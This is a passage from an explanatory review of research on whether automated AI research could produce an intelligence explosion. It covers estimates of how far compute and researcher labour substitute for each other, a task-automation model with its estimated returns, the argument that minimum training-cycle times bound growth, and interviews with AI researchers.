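One analysis counts all research compute equally. Companies bought far more compute per researcher as it became relatively cheaper, which gives an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher when the cost of labour doubles relative to compute. Labour and compute are then strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily prevent acceleration.

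The other analysis counts only experiments close in size to a company's main training runs. If its research compute and main runs both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Each one also costs more, because the runs have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. The resulting estimate of *σ* is −0.10. *σ* can't be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

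| Data | All research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar to the main ones. But the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, so even the more favourable analysis doesn't always find substitutes.

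It is hard to choose between the analyses. The one that counts all compute has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the main training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and it changes it completely. The analysis of large experiments has a more basic problem. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect *σ*, but a changing ratio would. The assumption also implies that the number of large experiments a company could run stayed the same throughout the decade, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

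Even the ratio for OpenAI in 2024 is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of the company's research and development compute. That would make the ratio about nine to one instead of one to three, though the two figures may not count the same things. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

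A common reply is that researchers can test an idea on a small model and predict how it would work on a large one. If a test at one thousandth of full size is good enough, researchers can run 1,000 small tests with the compute needed for one full-sized experiment.

This helps, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The company gets 1,000 times as many experiments once, and after that the number is fixed again. To escape the limit this way, AI systems would have to keep getting better at prediction, so that tests at one ten-thousandth of full size were enough, and later tests at one hundred-thousandth.

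There is also evidence that tests on small models can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training became 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest ones. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8 times for small models and 98 times for the largest. Someone who tested only small models would have missed most of the improvement. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing several sizes and extrapolating, as long as the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.

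A company can also buy more compute. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and those chips help produce better models. Progress that depends on this loop would no longer come from software alone, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Power supplies and capital may also run short.

Automated researchers run on chips that their experiments also need. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but the announcement, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, doesn't give the current figure.

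### Tasks that only people can do

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a case where compute for experiments is plentiful but AI systems still can't do every part of research. The model divides research into many tasks, all of which contribute to the result but only some of which AI can do. AI can improve either by becoming able to do more of the tasks (capability) or by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks it already does (efficiency).

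If AI systems can do 90% of the tasks at a company with 100 researchers, all 100 people can move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour as before. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, research output can rise to at most 10 times its previous level, even with unlimited AI labour.

If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the ceiling is higher. For example, suppose only people can judge which ideas are promising. With enough cheap AI labour, the company can test many more ideas, including ones that a good judge would have rejected. If *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *σ* now measures how well tasks substitute for one another, the most that output can be multiplied by is

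1 / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)).

Tadepalli uses a *σ* of 0.61. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is then about 366 times the original output. Getting near it takes an enormous amount of AI labour:

| AI labour, in researcher equivalents | Output if *σ* is 0 | Output if *σ* is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 9,900 | 10 times | 68 times |
| 99,900 | 10 times | 206 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 366 times |

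Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires AI both to become more efficient and to take on new tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, output levels off as it approaches the ceiling. Taking on more tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same amount of AI labour over more work.

### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli gives each kind of improvement a measure like *r*. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, with the number of chips fixed. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. Progress accelerates only if both are above 1.

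For efficiency, he estimates that the work AI can do with a given amount of compute doubles about 1.33 times a year, while the number of research staff at leading companies doubles about 1.24 times a year. The ratio of the two rates is 1.07.

For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and more compute for the rest. From the time people took on METR's longer tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the work that still requires people. This gives a return of 3.45.

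| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the 200,000 simulations, which drew each input at random from a plausible range. Tadepalli explains that he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, so the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model would.

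The efficiency estimate is so close to 1 that reasonable changes move it below that threshold. It combines four estimates of annual progress, which range from a factor of 1.09 to a factor of 3.2. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the highest because it is the only one that concerns the cost of running models, which determines how much AI labour a company has. If all four had equal weight, the efficiency returns would be 0.92. He also counts only staff as research effort. If he used his higher growth rate for staff and experimental compute combined, the returns would be 0.80.

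The capability estimate has more room for error, but its inputs are weak. The 60% figure depends on the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If he had used all 27 tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon would automate only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns would be about 1.4. METR chose these tasks to test AI systems, so they may not be typical of research.

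Nobody has estimated how well AI labour can substitute for human researchers across research tasks. The 0.61 figure comes from a model of the whole economy, and the ceiling is extremely sensitive to it. At 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, automating 90% of tasks would raise the ceiling to about 760,000 times the original output, which is so high that it would barely limit progress.

The model also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

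- **Other uses of compute.** The only compute in the model runs automated researchers. A shortage of chips for experiments or training could stop an explosion that the model predicts.
- **AI that outperforms people.** If an AI system became much better than the best researchers at choosing directions, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at that task. Some forecasts of an explosion depend on exactly this ability.
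- **Full automation.** Some tasks always require people in the model, although their share can shrink towards zero. If AI systems learned to do all the tasks, the ceiling would disappear.

### The time each round takes

Even with enough chips and no need for people, a better AI system can't help build its successor until it exists. AI researchers design a change, the company trains or modifies a model, and the new model starts work on the next change. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time". He takes the term from fields such as epidemiology, where it means the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. The Jones equation omits this delay because it treats improvement as continuous.

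The delay matters most when equations predict infinite capability by a particular date. Each trip around the loop adds a finite amount, so reaching infinity would take infinitely many trips. They can fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. It does in Solomonoff's example, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. But if the *n*th trip takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), ten trips take 2.9 years and a hundred take 5.2. The total time grows without limit, so only finitely many trips can happen before any given date.

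Ord shows that larger improvements can't compensate for a generation time that shrinks too slowly. Even if each generation multiplied capability by an astronomical number, capability would still be finite on every date. If the generation time does shrink quickly enough, capability can grow without limit in a finite time even when each improvement is smaller than the last, provided that the improvements add up without limit.

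Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. In one of Ord's equations, for example, the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* × log(*A*), where *A* is the level of capability. With suitable units, capability might be 10 at the start, 100 after a year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. Each number is the square of the one before, so the number of zeros doubles every year. Growth like this requires a very particular equation if improvement is continuous, but if each generation takes a fixed time, it happens whenever the gain per generation rises more than in proportion to capability. Ord therefore considers it the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth.

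### If training takes three months

If every improvement requires a new model, and training one takes at least three months, then at most four improvements can happen in a year, so capability can't become infinite by any date. But if each improvement doubles efficiency, software still becomes 16 times as efficient in a year.

The same three-month minimum would change the earlier example, in which *r* is 1.6 and efficiency becomes infinite after 5.3 years. It wouldn't affect the first seven doublings, which each take longer than three months and together take 4.1 years. The equation then gives infinitely many doublings in the remaining 15 months, but only about five fit if each needs its own three-month training run. Software would be about 4,000 times as efficient by then, and its efficiency would continue to double every three months.

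A company could get around the minimum by improving its models without training new ones from scratch. Ord notes that a system can redesign the software around a model in seconds, whereas better pre-training takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. But he expects the gains from very short loops to run out quickly if everything else stays the same. The company could also use more efficient software to finish training sooner, but it would give up some of the capability it could have gained by training for the full three months.

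Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Growth would start at the pace set by human researchers and speed up as AI systems shortened the time between generations. Once that time could get no shorter, growth would be exponential at a much higher rate, and it would eventually level off as the room for improvement ran out. He warns that a limit on generation time wouldn't make the process slow. If AI made research ten times as fast and then stopped accelerating it, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

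### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5.

In 15 interviews, researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce many ideas. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones. If so, judging ideas may be among the last tasks in Tadepalli's model to require people.

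A more optimistic researcher at a leading AI company called human time "one massive binding constraint", but expected this constraint to disappear once models could evaluate their own answers well enough. A professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck when AI could run complete research cycles, and that companies would then try to remove people from the process.

Field and colleagues didn't ask researchers to rank the limits, so the interviews don't show which one researchers think is most important. Even if ideas are harder to automate, that may not stop progress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and all the interviews took place before the 2026 models came out. Field and colleagues' list of constraints also leaves out the time it takes to train a model.

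### How well researchers have measured the limits

The argument about time is the most secure of the three because it is a mathematical proof. It shows what follows if the generation time has a minimum, but the minimum is an empirical question, and Ord gives only rough figures. This gap should be the easiest to fill, since a company knows when each of its training runs began and ended. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

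The evidence doesn't settle whether labour and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. The most convincing test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest either running the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, this would suggest that the two are complements.

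The limit set by tasks that still depend on people has the most data behind it, but much of that data is indirect. It uses METR's tasks as a proxy for AI research and a model of the whole economy as a proxy for the relationship between research tasks. Anthropic has better data on the tasks. It has sorted its work on developing models into 378 categories, with the staff time spent on each and a rating of how far AI has automated it. But the company has published only the overall shares, so Tadepalli couldn't use the list to find out which tasks still depend on people.
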